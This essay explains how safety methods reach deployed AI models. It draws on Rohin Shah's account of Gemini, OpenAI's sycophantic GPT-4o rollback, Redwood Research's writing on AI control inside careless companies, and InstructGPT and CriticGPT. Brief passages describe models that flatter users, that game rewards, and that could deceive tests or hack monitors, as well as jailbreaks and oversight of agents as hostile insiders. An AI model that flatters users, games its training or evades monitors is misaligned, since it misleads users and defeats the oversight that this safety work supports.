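# How safety methods get adopted inside AI companies and other large engineering organisations

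## How a safety method reaches a deployed model

A safety method is a technique that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm. It may be a set of training examples that teaches a chatbot to refuse certain requests, a test that engineers run before a release, or a filter that catches dangerous questions before the chatbot answers them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, employ researchers to invent these methods, but those researchers rarely run the product. Other teams train the model, put it on servers and are responsible for its speed, price and quality, so a safety method doesn't protect anyone until those teams accept it.

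Software companies faced this difficulty before AI laboratories did. A security specialist who wants programmers to use a bug-finding tool or switch to a safer programming language also has to persuade people who have their own deadlines.

In AI companies and other large engineering organisations, a safety method is adopted when it runs routinely in the training, testing or serving of a real system and someone is responsible for maintaining it. A new method can use computing power, delay a release, take up engineers' time and require extra work from everyone who must comply with it. It can also cause a regression, in which a change meant to improve one property of the system makes another worse.

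### The stages of making a model

Companies divide the work differently and publish only part of how they do it, so it is clearer who owns some stages than others.

Development starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This stage produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. A specialised group usually runs pretraining and also chooses the architecture, the layout of the network, partly based on how fast the finished model will run.

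Safety researchers can influence pretraining through the data. Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, gave an example on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work; alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend.) Two or three years before the interview, researchers liked the idea of adding alignment papers to the pretraining data so that models could later help with alignment research. Many would now rather filter such text out, because it may teach a model to play a malicious AI and may show it the safeguards it would have to evade. A developer that had followed the earlier advice would have had to wait for another pretraining run to undo it. Safety researchers can also inform the choice of architecture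 by supplying measurements. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, list one called opaque serial depth, which estimates how much step-by-step reasoning an architecture allows without leaving readable text.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. Engineers first train the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning: the model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals rates the answers, and the training process updates the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and what users like, and how much each signal counts shapes how the model behaves. A safety method can therefore enter post-training as a dataset or as a reward signal. Post-training also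 continues after launch. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its May 2024 launch, many of them bundles of minor adjustments that engineers had tested separately.

At Google DeepMind, the post-training organisation for Gemini, the company's main model family, is responsible for this stage. Anca Dragan, who started out as head of safety, co-leads it. A separate team, Gemini Safety, works between the researchers and the product. Google DeepMind has advertised a post in that team, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, whose holder works with both Shah's group and the post-training organisation. The listed duties include owning "the path from research to production".

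The next step is evaluation, and OpenAI described four kinds in May 2025. Engineers run the candidate model on fixed datasets of mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff talk to it and judge how it feels. Safety teams run their own tests. Finally, a small number of users receive the new model in an A/B test, so that the company can compare their reactions with those of other users. Some of the safety tests could block a launch, chiefly those for direct harm by a malicious user. Tests for deception and for hallucination (confident false statements) served mostly to track progress, so a launch could go ahead despite a bad result.

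Many people in AI safety want dangerous-capability tests before every release. Shah objects that launch schedules are tight, so the rule encourages companies to use tests that are quick to run. He would instead set the alarm threshold well below the level of real danger and accept a result from the previous model, or from a month earlier. His argument holds only if capabilities rise smoothly from one model to the next, as Shah believes they do. He makes an exception for a model's propensities, because small changes in post-training can shift them. He said that before any launch, Google DeepMind tests whether a model will help to write a suicide note or incite violence.

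Senior managers decide whether to release the model, weighing all of this evidence along with the launch schedule. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI completed the rollout of a GPT-4o update that turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulses. Some expert testers had reported beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Results from the evaluation datasets and the A/B test looked good, and managers launched the update, which OpenAI later said was "the wrong call".

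A released model runs on a serving stack, the software and hardware that deliver its answers to users, which infrastructure engineers generally maintain. Safety staff can change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. They can also add an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal values, or a filter outside the model, a separate program that inspects requests or answers and blocks or flags the bad ones. Although a probe is small and reads values the model already computes, Shah and Farquhar call adding one "quite a complex change in production", since it touches many parts of the infrastructure.

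### Shah's account of Gemini

Shah's interview is one of the more detailed public descriptions of how these stages affect each other. The host, Robert Wiblin, recorded it on 4 December 2025, and 80,000 Hours published it in 2026. Shah stressed that he spoke for himself and not for Google, and his experience comes from one company.

Shah starts from the premise that Google must produce a single set of weights and run it on a single serving stack. That one system has to follow instructions, behave safely, speak many languages and answer quickly. Shah guesses that there are about a hundred such requirements, though he offered no count. They interact because post-training adjusts the same weights that the model uses for everything else, so a change made for safety can damage something that nobody thought to check.

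OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o is evidence from another company for his point about interactions. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In this case, product improvements harmed safety rather than the other way around. Teams that guard a model's other properties therefore have the same reason to fear a safety researcher's dataset as safety researchers have to fear those teams' datasets.

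Filters outside the model avoid much of this. A filter affects only the requests it acts on, and engineers can aim it at a particular kind of prompt, so Shah finds filters much easier to update than weights. OpenAI's repairs also suggest that changes outside the weights are faster. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm quickly. The full return to the earlier model began on Monday and took about 24 hours, although that model already existed and needed no training. Filters have drawbacks, including false positives (harmless requests flagged as bad), and Shah warned that a filter cannot solve every problem.

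Shah bases his advice to outsiders on these many constraints. He suggests that people who worry about AI, who tend to see the companies as adversaries, model them as "apathetic" instead. He does not mean this literally. He thinks the companies care about safety but can make only a few safety changes at a time, because each takes long to check and everyone is busy. He therefore advises outsiders to spell out exactly what a company needs to do and why it will not hurt the other properties the company wants to protect. His criteria for research that a company can use follow from the same reasoning.

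Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research (the study of models' inner workings) in Shah's team, gave Wiblin a compatible account in July 2025. He said that a large organisation has no single decision-maker. People protect different interests, and they escalate disagreements until someone senior enough settles them. Nanda now thinks he was badly wrong to assume that someone in the company would already have made any change worth making. Companies generally employ nobody whose whole job is to look across the organisation for missed opportunities, and some safety improvements that no one opposes will come very late, or never, unless a safety team makes them happen. It helps if the safety team does the work first, since managers find it easier to accept "the code you have already written for us".

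A company that makes only a few safety changes at a time may lack the capacity for more, or it may care little about safety. Capacity is also partly a choice, because a company that assigned more engineers to safety could check and install more changes. Shah's evidence of good faith is that DeepMind has paid for an AGI safety team since well before he joined, when it did not need to. That shows some commitment, but not how much. His practical advice holds in either case, because a busy ally and an indifferent manager will both prefer a finished, low-risk proposal to an appeal.

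A listener asked whether Shah's team could veto the training or release of a dangerous model. It cannot; its role is advisory. If Shah sees a problem he takes it to Dragan, his manager, and if she agrees she takes it one level higher with a recommendation not to launch. Should Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagree, Pichai's decision stands. Shah thinks a veto the wrong thing to want. It casts the team as the company's opponent, whereas he sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. (He is equally doubtful that public commitments bind a company.)

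The arrangement depends heavily on who holds which post. Dragan knows the safety arguments and has authority over post-training, and a successor might have neither. A company can also overrule advice because a metric looks good, as OpenAI did with its testers' impressions. A pre-launch test with an agreed threshold is harder to overrule, because managers have accepted in advance what a bad score means. For everything else, an advisory team needs the consent of whoever is in charge of the stage it wants to change.

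This is why Shah says implementation is the bottleneck. He said his team has plenty of ideas, and the slow part is making sure that each one doesn't harm the rest of Gemini. Over the past year or two, the team has needed more people who will "do the obvious thing and land it", and more software engineering relative to machine-learning research.

Later documents from the same team support his account, at least of how the team spends its time. Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because these took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. A newer group, Deep Alignment, now picks projects likely to carry over to future systems and works with the Gemini teams to get them into production. Google DeepMind also set up a subteam, Applied Interpretability, to make models in production safer with techniques that use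 the models' internal values. In a July 2026 hiring post, Google DeepMind said it expected a growing share of the safety team's effort to go into putting research into practice. It added that the team had less freedom than before to fit roles to the people it hired, because it had more ongoing responsibilities.

The claim about the bottleneck fits problems that already have a plausible remedy, but other problems still lack one. Shah and Farquhar say that tests able to withstand a deliberately deceptive model would be hugely important but look close to intractable. Adding engineers would not be enough to make such tests feasible.

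### From a published method to a maintained routine

Reports that a company "uses" a safety method can mean very different things. At the earliest stage, the method exists only as a published description with experimental results. Shah's team has published MONA, a training technique that rewards a model for each step separately, so that it gains nothing by setting up a cheat in one step and benefiting from it in a later one. Shah thinks companies could plausibly use MONA, but he conceded that the paper hardly addresses how it would affect a model's overall performance.

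In a trial, researchers or engineers run the method on a realistic task or a candidate model to learn what it does and what drawbacks it has before anyone relies on it. Trials can end in rejection. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into parts that people may be able to interpret, on a range of practical tasks. The results were mostly negative, and the researchers moved most of their effort elsewhere.

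A safety method is deployed when it runs in a system that people depend on. Publication and deployment are easy to confuse when the same company does both. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they write that their findings "have informed" the probes now used in user-facing versions of Gemini. This does not establish that the production probes match the published ones, so the paper's accuracy figures cannot be taken as measures of the product's performance.

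A deployed method can still fall out of use when the model changes or the engineer who understood it leaves. It becomes routine once someone is responsible for maintaining it and the next release includes it by default. Before its April 2025 update, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, a model's habit of reflecting users back at themselves. None of this research had become part of the deployment process, and no deployment test tracked sycophancy. The company began adding such tests after it withdrew the update.

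Researchers who lack the authority to add a method to the pipeline have four broad strategies for getting it in. They can serve other teams' existing goals, so that a safety improvement also solves a product team's problem. They can start small, with a dataset, metric or monitor that fits an existing step and that engineers can remove without rebuilding anything. They can build tools that safety and product teams share, and a track record of results that others can check, so that people have fewer doubts about each further use and it takes fewer resources. They can also form coalitions of teams that support the same change for different reasons.

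## Why a small addition is easier to accept than a new component

A dataset, a metric or a monitor (a program that watches a system's activity and raises alerts) is a small addition to an existing pipeline. A new component is a part that the pipeline lacks, so engineers have to build it and maintain it for as long as it runs. The advice to start small depends on four premises about large engineering organisations. None is specific to AI, and all have exceptions.

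### The premises

Engineers' time is scarcer than ideas, as Shah said of Google DeepMind. A safety proposal therefore competes with every other proposal for engineers, and a company may choose a modest method that takes one engineer a week over a better one that takes five engineers a year.

The more teams' work a change touches, the more regressions it can cause, and each one can lead to a dispute. If a dataset meant to make medical answers safer also makes the model worse at Portuguese, the people responsible for Portuguese have to find the problem, trace it to the dataset and negotiate a fix.

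People often resist changes that burden them and benefit somebody else. A safety check that delays every answer makes work harder for the engineers who have to keep answers fast. The benefit goes to users or the public, often years later, and the engineers rarely get credit for preventing a disaster.

A reviewer can reasonably accept weaker evidence for a change that is easy to reverse. The expected loss from a bad change is roughly the chance that it does harm, multiplied by the harm per day and the number of days before someone removes it. If engineers can remove one change in a day and another only after a three-month training run, the same mistake does about ninety times as much harm in the second case. This reasoning holds only if somebody notices the harm, since a fault that no test measures can stay in place however easy it is to remove. A dataset is also less reversible than it looks,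 because dropping it from the next training run does not remove what an existing model has already learned from it.

Everett Rogers, an American sociologist, reached similar conclusions from studies of how farmers, doctors and villagers took up new practices. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, he argued that people adopt an innovation sooner if they see an advantage over what they do now, if it fits their habits and values, if it is simple, if they can try it on a limited scale and if others can observe the results. A small addition does well on compatibility, simplicity and trial, but not necessarily on perceived advantage or visible results. Rogers observed that preventive innovations such as seat belts spread slowly because people must act now to avoid an event that might not have happened anyway. Most safety methods have the same problem. Much of his evidence concerned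 individuals who decided for themselves, whereas a safety method in an AI company needs several teams to agree, and a manager can sometimes overrule them all.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that each property of a model that a change touches has an independent 2% chance of getting worse. A change that touches 3 properties has a 0.98^3, or about 94%, chance of making none of them worse. For a change that touches 40, that chance falls to 0.98^40, or about 45%, so the change is more likely than not to make at least one worse.

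A model's properties all depend on the same weights, so their risks of getting worse are not independent. Suppose each property a change could affect has a 2% risk of getting worse. If the properties always got worse together, the chance of no regression would be 98%, however many there were. If no two ever got worse together, the risks would add up, leaving a 94% chance of no regression for a small change that could affect 3 properties and 20% for a large one that could affect 40. The chance therefore lies between 94% and 98% for the small change and between 20% and 98% for the large one. A reviewer can accept the small change without knowing how the properties are linked, but would need to know a great deal about those links before trusting the large one.

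The 2% also depends on what else goes into the same release, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. A dataset that passed its tests in March may do damage in a June release that also includes someone else's new reward signal.

A dataset of a few thousand training examples is a small file, but it can in principle affect all 40 properties, while an external filter with far more code may affect very few. Datasets still count as small additions because engineers can try one with little effort and check it with evaluations they already run.

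### What a company can use

Shah gave 80,000 Hours criteria for outside researchers who want a company to use their work more or less immediately. He had presented them earlier in a talk called "How to theorize so empiricists will listen". He accepts that other research has other purposes.

His simplest advice is to ask someone at the company before starting, which he thinks surprisingly few researchers do. (Shah gets too many such emails to answer properly himself, but he expects most of the people who report to him would be happy to talk.)

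The problem a safety method addresses must be one the company cares about at the time. Shah's example is jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A year or two before the interview, researchers were publishing many successful jailbreaks as proof that companies could not align their models. Shah said staff at Google DeepMind hadn't tried to stop them, because the models were too weak for misuse to worry anyone much. The company started trying once the models became more capable, and he said it would now definitely use research on defences.

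The research should also offer a solution, a metric or an evaluation. Work that only helps people understand a phenomenon is unlikely to get used unless it concerns a core problem. Shah still thinks such work is worth doing, since it can lead to solutions later.

Researchers need to measure a proposed solution's drawbacks as well as its benefits. They normally check whether a method solves the intended problem, but Shah also wants to know how much computing power it needs and how long it makes users wait. He says a method that runs many extra steps between the model finishing its answer and the user seeing it is "probably a nonstarter". He also counts organisational complexity as a drawback, meaning how many teams have to change something.

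Finally, researchers should use the simplest method that works. Shah complained that academic publishing favours complicated methods, and that researchers often compare them with a standard method that nobody has spent enough time tuning. The new method then looks better than it is. A company that adopted it would take on complexity that an afternoon spent tuning the old one might have made unnecessary. Shah advises researchers to try hard to make the obvious approach work, and to move on only if it really fails.

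Shah named datasets, metrics, evaluations and monitors as relatively easy to implement. Post-training already uses datasets, so engineers can add one, train the model and compare the result with the previous version. Sometimes they have to drop the dataset because it makes the model worse at something unrelated. Shah said he would find a dataset fairly compelling if it improved the target metric by a decent amount without harming three other obvious metrics. A dataset that meets this standard is worth trying, but Gemini has many more requirements, which the company's own evaluations have to cover.

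A metric or an evaluation is safer still, because it doesn't change the model. It takes computing power and someone's attention, and it can delay a launch if managers insist on waiting for the result. But Shah and Farquhar write that even an approximate number for a vague concept can let staff easily make decisions that once needed an expert. Their team worked with Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, to combine many benchmarks into one score for a model's general capability. The team mainly wanted an early sign of accelerating progress, but the score also helped them choose which models to assess first.

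A monitor can run beside the model and send alerts to a team without changing the model's answers. Shah contrasts this with a method that has to both read the model's internal values and act in the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. The team that runs the servers would have to extract the internal values and pass them on quickly, and the scaffold's maintainers would have to receive them and decide what to do. Each group would have to keep the connection working whenever the other changed its code, and a new model would change what the internal values mean. When the method failed, someone would first have to work out whose fault it was. A team that wanted to install it would need everyone's agreement at the start and their cooperation afterwards.

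Some research that has influenced Google DeepMind does not fit these criteria neatly. When asked which external research had been most useful, Shah first named work on AI control by Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation. AI control aims to prevent harm even from AI systems that are trying to cause it. Shah's team already planned to monitor its AI systems, and Redwood contributed concepts and a way to evaluate how well monitoring works. Shah's exception for core problems covers this work, but it means that the criteria describe the quickest route into a company rather than the only one.

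### Ten people inside a careless company

Shah's advice assumes a company with a safety team and managers who would like a safer model. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considers a much worse situation. A company is rushing to build powerful AI and pays only lip service to the dangers. Ten of its employees seriously worry about catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers never intended. The company lets them act on their own initiative, but they have little political capital. Their best hope is to make tolerating their work easier for the company than firing them.

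Shlegeris concludes that whatever the ten install must use little computing power, since he imagines them having perhaps 3% of the company's total. It must also be very easy for other people to comply with, because the company will remove any technique that makes someone else's work harder. Anything closely tied to another team's work therefore has to be very simple, although the ten can build complicated machinery for use within their own team. Shlegeris says thinking this through made him keener on techniques that keep most of the complexity inside a single team.

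Other teams object to the part of a method that affects them, so the advice to start small is more useful when applied to that part than to the whole system. A large, elaborate system can still be a small addition from their point of view. However, the people who built it would have to maintain it themselves, and it might not last after they leave.

Shah disagreed in the comments. His biggest objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's workflow harder. He also thought Shlegeris was vastly underestimating the complexity of production systems and of the companies that build them. Shlegeris replied that Shah was relying too much on his experience of Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most, and that he was mostly thinking of AI systems the company uses internally.

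Shah acknowledged elsewhere in the discussion that he might be generalising from Google. But he counted even pestering colleagues for information as a burden on their workflow, and he thinks information normally flows poorly in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people. He was willing to bet that most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would agree if surveyed. Another commenter sided with Shah, arguing that engineers get something barely working and move on, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

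The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Shah accepts that a useful method can have a low burden and denies only that the burden can be zero. He later added that the ten could probably monitor the company's internal use of AI by reviewing activity after it happens, so that nobody has to wait. He thought this would still make some workflows harder, but not by much, especially if the monitoring also produced analyses that the company wanted for its own reasons. Even with a low burden, the ten should plan on needing some goodwill from other teams from the first day.

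They also disagreed about computing power. Ten people among roughly a thousand researchers make up 1% of the staff, which suggests 1% of the computing power. A commenter, evidently Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt, had persuaded him to raise the figure to 3%. The commenter argued that the ten could justify many of their projects to people who did not share their worries. Examples are monitoring internal use and training a model to give forecasts and advice. Shah also started from 1% but lowered his estimate to 0.3%. He argued that safety staff do not need much computing power and that, by the company's own standards, their work should be less useful than other researchers' work.

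For a hypothetical company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, these estimates, all of them guesses, range from $30 million to $300 million. Shah did not think the difference mattered much, because he believes people can do useful safety work with 0.3% of the computing budget. If he is right, the ten safety researchers will run short of other teams' cooperation before they run short of computing power. He also doubted that ten researchers chosen at random would accomplish much, and Shlegeris agreed that at least some of them would need unusual hustle and political savvy.

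### Trading usefulness for safety

Shlegeris later explained the reasoning behind this kind of advice, and its limits, in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In the model, a developer will give up at most an amount *B* of an AI system's usefulness for safety. Each safety measure reduces usefulness by *c* and increases safety by *s*, and the developer chooses the measures that give the largest total *s* while keeping the total *c* within *B*. A measure might reduce usefulness by, for instance, slowing all of a developer's work by 20%.

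Someone who wants more safety can then either invent techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or increase *B* by persuading the developer to sacrifice more usefulness.

The model suits a developer who shares the safety researcher's beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. It also suits a company that bargains with its own safety-minded staff. Suppose valuable employees might quit, and the company offers them concessions up to some limit on the total burden. If the employees can choose the concessions, they will pick those that improve safety most within that limit.

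Ranking measures by safety gained per unit of cost works well when each one is small compared with the budget, but it can mislead when a measure is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a budget of 5. A monitor would add 4 units of safety at a cost of 1, and a new training method would add 10 at a cost of 5. The monitor has the better ratio, but buying it leaves too little for the training method, so the developer gets 4 units instead of 10. Similarly, a safety team that always proposes the step with the best ratio can use up its company's patience before it proposes a larger measure that would have added more safety.

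The model fails more seriously when the pressure on a developer comes from people whose beliefs or priorities differ from the safety researcher's. The developer then tries to satisfy those people, and its decision to adopt a measure depends less on how much safety the measure provides. Shlegeris gives several examples. A company worried about internal criticism from employees who haven't thought hard about the subject will choose whatever appeases them most easily. Outside risk assessors have to concentrate on what they can justify to their own audience. Legislators have to choose measures in advance and pick ones that outsiders can verify.

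In such cases Shlegeris recommends judging a measure by its political feasibility, meaning how much effort it will take to get the company to act. The loss of usefulness affects this, but he thinks it may account for less than half. It also matters how easy the request is to understand, who likes it and whether anyone can check that the company complied. He suspects these cases may matter more than the simple bargain. This limits the argument for small additions, which is about losing less usefulness, because a visible measure that sacrifices a lot of usefulness can get into a product ahead of one that sacrifices little and does more good.

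Shah also worries about outsiders who ask companies to prove their commitment by spending resources. A company could announce that it had spent 1,000 hours deciding what to do about a model even if its staff had spent those hours running tests and ignoring the results. He told 80,000 Hours that he refuses requests whose only purpose is to signal concern.

### Whether cheap methods are strong enough

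A method that a busy company accepts because it takes so little effort may do very little against the most severe risks. One reader of the Redwood post raised this concern about low-effort control techniques. The reader pointed out that coding agents are getting better at hacking, and that many monitors are software a capable agent could attack. During testing, companies also run versions of their models that refuse nothing, give them targets to attack and watch them less closely. The reader would welcome a set of low-effort techniques that companies could adopt, but feared that better hacking would cancel much of the benefit.

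Shlegeris still thinks it reasonably likely that a few people installing techniques that require little sacrifice from companies will be an important source of risk reduction. But he is "less into this theory of change" than he was, and more interested in pushing companies to accept larger sacrifices. He also worries that years of adopting the companies' point of view have biased him towards asking what people with weak influence should do, and away from asking how to make companies change their behaviour in major ways.

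Acceptance depends on how much a method burdens other teams, so a powerful method can still be easy to accept if one team does the hard work. Some methods can't work this way. A rule that forbids a company from using its best model internally until tests are complete affects everybody, however cleverly it is engineered.

Another reply builds on a comment on *Ten people on the inside* that the only safety techniques that count are those a company deploys in time. If a careless company would reject every demanding method, an easy one that removes a tenth of the risk is better than an excellent one the company never uses. This argument is sound for the company Shlegeris describes but weaker for one that could be persuaded to do more, because a safety team that asks only for easy methods may never find out what else the company would have accepted.

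Supporters of small steps can also argue that these lead to larger ones. Karl Weick, an American organisational psychologist, made the classic case in *Small Wins* (1984), an article about social problems. He thought that people who define a problem on a vast scale become overwhelmed and think less clearly. He recommended small wins, meaning concrete, finished results of moderate importance. In one of his examples, American librarians persuaded the Library of Congress to stop classifying books on gay liberation under abnormal sexual relations. A result like that changes little by itself, but a series of them can attract allies, discourage opponents and lower resistance to the next request.

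In Weick's account, small wins tend to be scattered and may have only a general direction in common. This is a serious limitation for safety methods. Ten successful datasets may earn a safety team enough trust to propose something bigger, but somebody still has to build a separate system to control what AI agents are allowed to do inside a company.

Shah's own plans include such a system. He told 80,000 Hours that companies should treat AI agents as potentially hostile insiders. Each agent would have a separate identity from the employee it works for, and would have to request each permission individually, with a written justification. This would be a new component, because it would affect everyone who uses an agent and would need new infrastructure. His team has begun with an easier piece. Shah and Farquhar report that the team has worked with Google's security teams to build monitoring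 systems and integrate them into agents that the company uses internally.

The same paper suggests that starting early can help a company get more complex changes into production. It credits Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models, with prompting staff to start on safeguards well before they were needed. It says the early start was particularly useful for activation probes, which turned out to be complicated to install. Advance notice makes engineers' time less scarce because they can schedule the work before a launch depends on it. However, the researchers are assessing a policy they helped to write, and no one can observe how the probes would have fared without it.

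Safety researchers disagree about how to win larger commitments. In its July 2026 hiring post, Google DeepMind's safety team said it prefers knowledge to advocacy because everyone wants AI systems to be safe and disputes are often about facts. Shah said in a comment that this preference matters most for internal decisions, such as how much time staff should spend on networking and building influence to help get safeguards into production. He said the team does not rule out advocacy, but tends to seek the ability to do things itself rather than the power to direct others. Shlegeris also sees evidence as a core strategy when a developer shares the safety researcher's values but rates the risk lower. When the developer weighs commercial gain differently, better evidence may not change its decision, and the researcher needs some form of leverage.

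## Human feedback training and the critique models added to it at OpenAI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Alignment researchers developed it before any company sold a popular chatbot, and it became a standard step in post-training. OpenAI's researchers later reused the pipeline to train models that criticise other models' work.

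### From alignment research to a product

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, recounted its early history in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate what it does and train it to do more of what they rate highly. He expected this to fail at some point, because people cannot evaluate everything a capable system does, and he wanted to work on that failure. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human evaluations were too expensive to train on, so they had little interest in what might go wrong later. So he decided to make the basic version work first.

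The first experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano had considered generating the feedback artificially, but his manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. An early attempt with language models in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year, hoping to start with RLHF and then go beyond it, and in 2018 he started a larger team. The team finished its first language project in 2019, after building a lot of infrastructure for training large models. Christiano admits his own schedule was about two and a half times too optimistic.

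A follow-up project on summarising text improved the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the researchers who had developed it then did much of the work of applying it to OpenAI's products, and their effort split off into a separate team, which Ryan Lowe ultimately led.

### What InstructGPT changed

OpenAI set out to improve GPT-3, a model it sold through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the model. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it often continued a customer's instruction instead of carrying it out. In one example, GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it responded with three more story assignments. InstructGPT, the same model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), wrote the story.

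Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a three-step training method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In the first step, about 40 contractors wrote ideal answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Most of the prompts in the project came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website.

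The second step turned human preferences into a number. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which is quicker than judging pairs one at a time: a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The researchers used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score *r*. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

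−log σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(other answer)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*).

The function σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the reward model predicts that a contractor will prefer it about 73% of the time. A 2-point lead raises this to 88%. The training loss is small when the reward model confidently predicts the contractor's choice and large when it confidently predicts the opposite.

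In the third step, the model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model's weights to raise the scores. The researchers subtracted from each score a penalty that grows as the answer becomes less probable under the version of the model from the first step. Without a penalty like this, a model can drift towards answers that score well only because the reward model misjudges them.

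Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They still preferred them 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The test prompts may have favoured InstructGPT because customers had written them for earlier versions of it, but the results were much the same on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

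The safety results were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but had no such advantage without that instruction, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked for toxic text. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests for social bias. During training, Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user, and they acknowledge that the model usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm.

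Safety therefore improved most where it coincided with what customers were paying for. Truthfulness caused no conflict, because a customer who wants a contract summarised doesn't want invented clauses. Refusing a request does conflict with what the customer wants, and the researchers left it for later work. The results also depended on whose preferences the model learned. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. They agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

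### Measuring the alignment tax

RLHF took little computing power compared with training GPT-3, which had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is the work of a computer that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day). Training the model to imitate contractors' answers took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, together about 1.8% of the original training. These figures leave out contractors' pay, researchers' time and experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues say that all the data collection and training cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

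RLHF also made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (common sense) and a test of French-to-English translation. Alignment researchers already called such losses an "alignment tax". The InstructGPT team measured the tax as a drop in scores on particular tests, which made it possible to compare remedies.

The remedy that worked best was to mix some of GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning. The model was trained to predict ordinary text as well as to score highly with the reward model, and a coefficient set the weight given to text prediction. This reduced the performance losses on every test, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still lagged on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD. Contractors liked the answers about as much as before. The researchers also tried strengthening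 the penalty that kept the model close to its starting point, but this lowered its reward significantly and never fully recovered the lost performance.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, warns that a technique with a high alignment tax, meaning a loss of performance on other tasks, "might not see adoption". A company would then have a reason to use a more capable model that nobody had aligned. RLHF passed the paper's test, but the test covered only the regressions the researchers looked for. As OpenAI discovered with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, a reward signal can also damage a property that no evaluation tracks.

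Customers got the full method some time after it was published. In the comments under his post, Christiano said that text-davinci-002, one of the models OpenAI sold in 2022, was trained by supervised tuning, which means imitating good answers. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used RLHF. ChatGPT followed at the end of November 2022. By mid-2024, OpenAI's researchers were writing that developers trained the most capable deployed systems with RLHF. Others had simplified the method by then. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, lists several variants, including direct preference optimisation, which learns from people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

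### CriticGPT

RLHF depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a rater misses a bug in a program, the training rewards the bug. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set out a plan to improve how models learn from human feedback and to build AI that helps people evaluate AI, which researchers call scalable oversight.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried this on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to read a question and an answer and write a critique, quoting parts of the answer and commenting on what is wrong with each. The training was almost the same as ChatGPT's. CriticGPT wrote several critiques, and contractors rated them. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model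 scored highly.

The main novelty was a step called tampering, in which contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each one as if they had caught it in review. They had access to an existing critic and were asked to choose bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. Without tampering, they would have had to check obscure claims about code that might contain nothing seriously wrong. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse.

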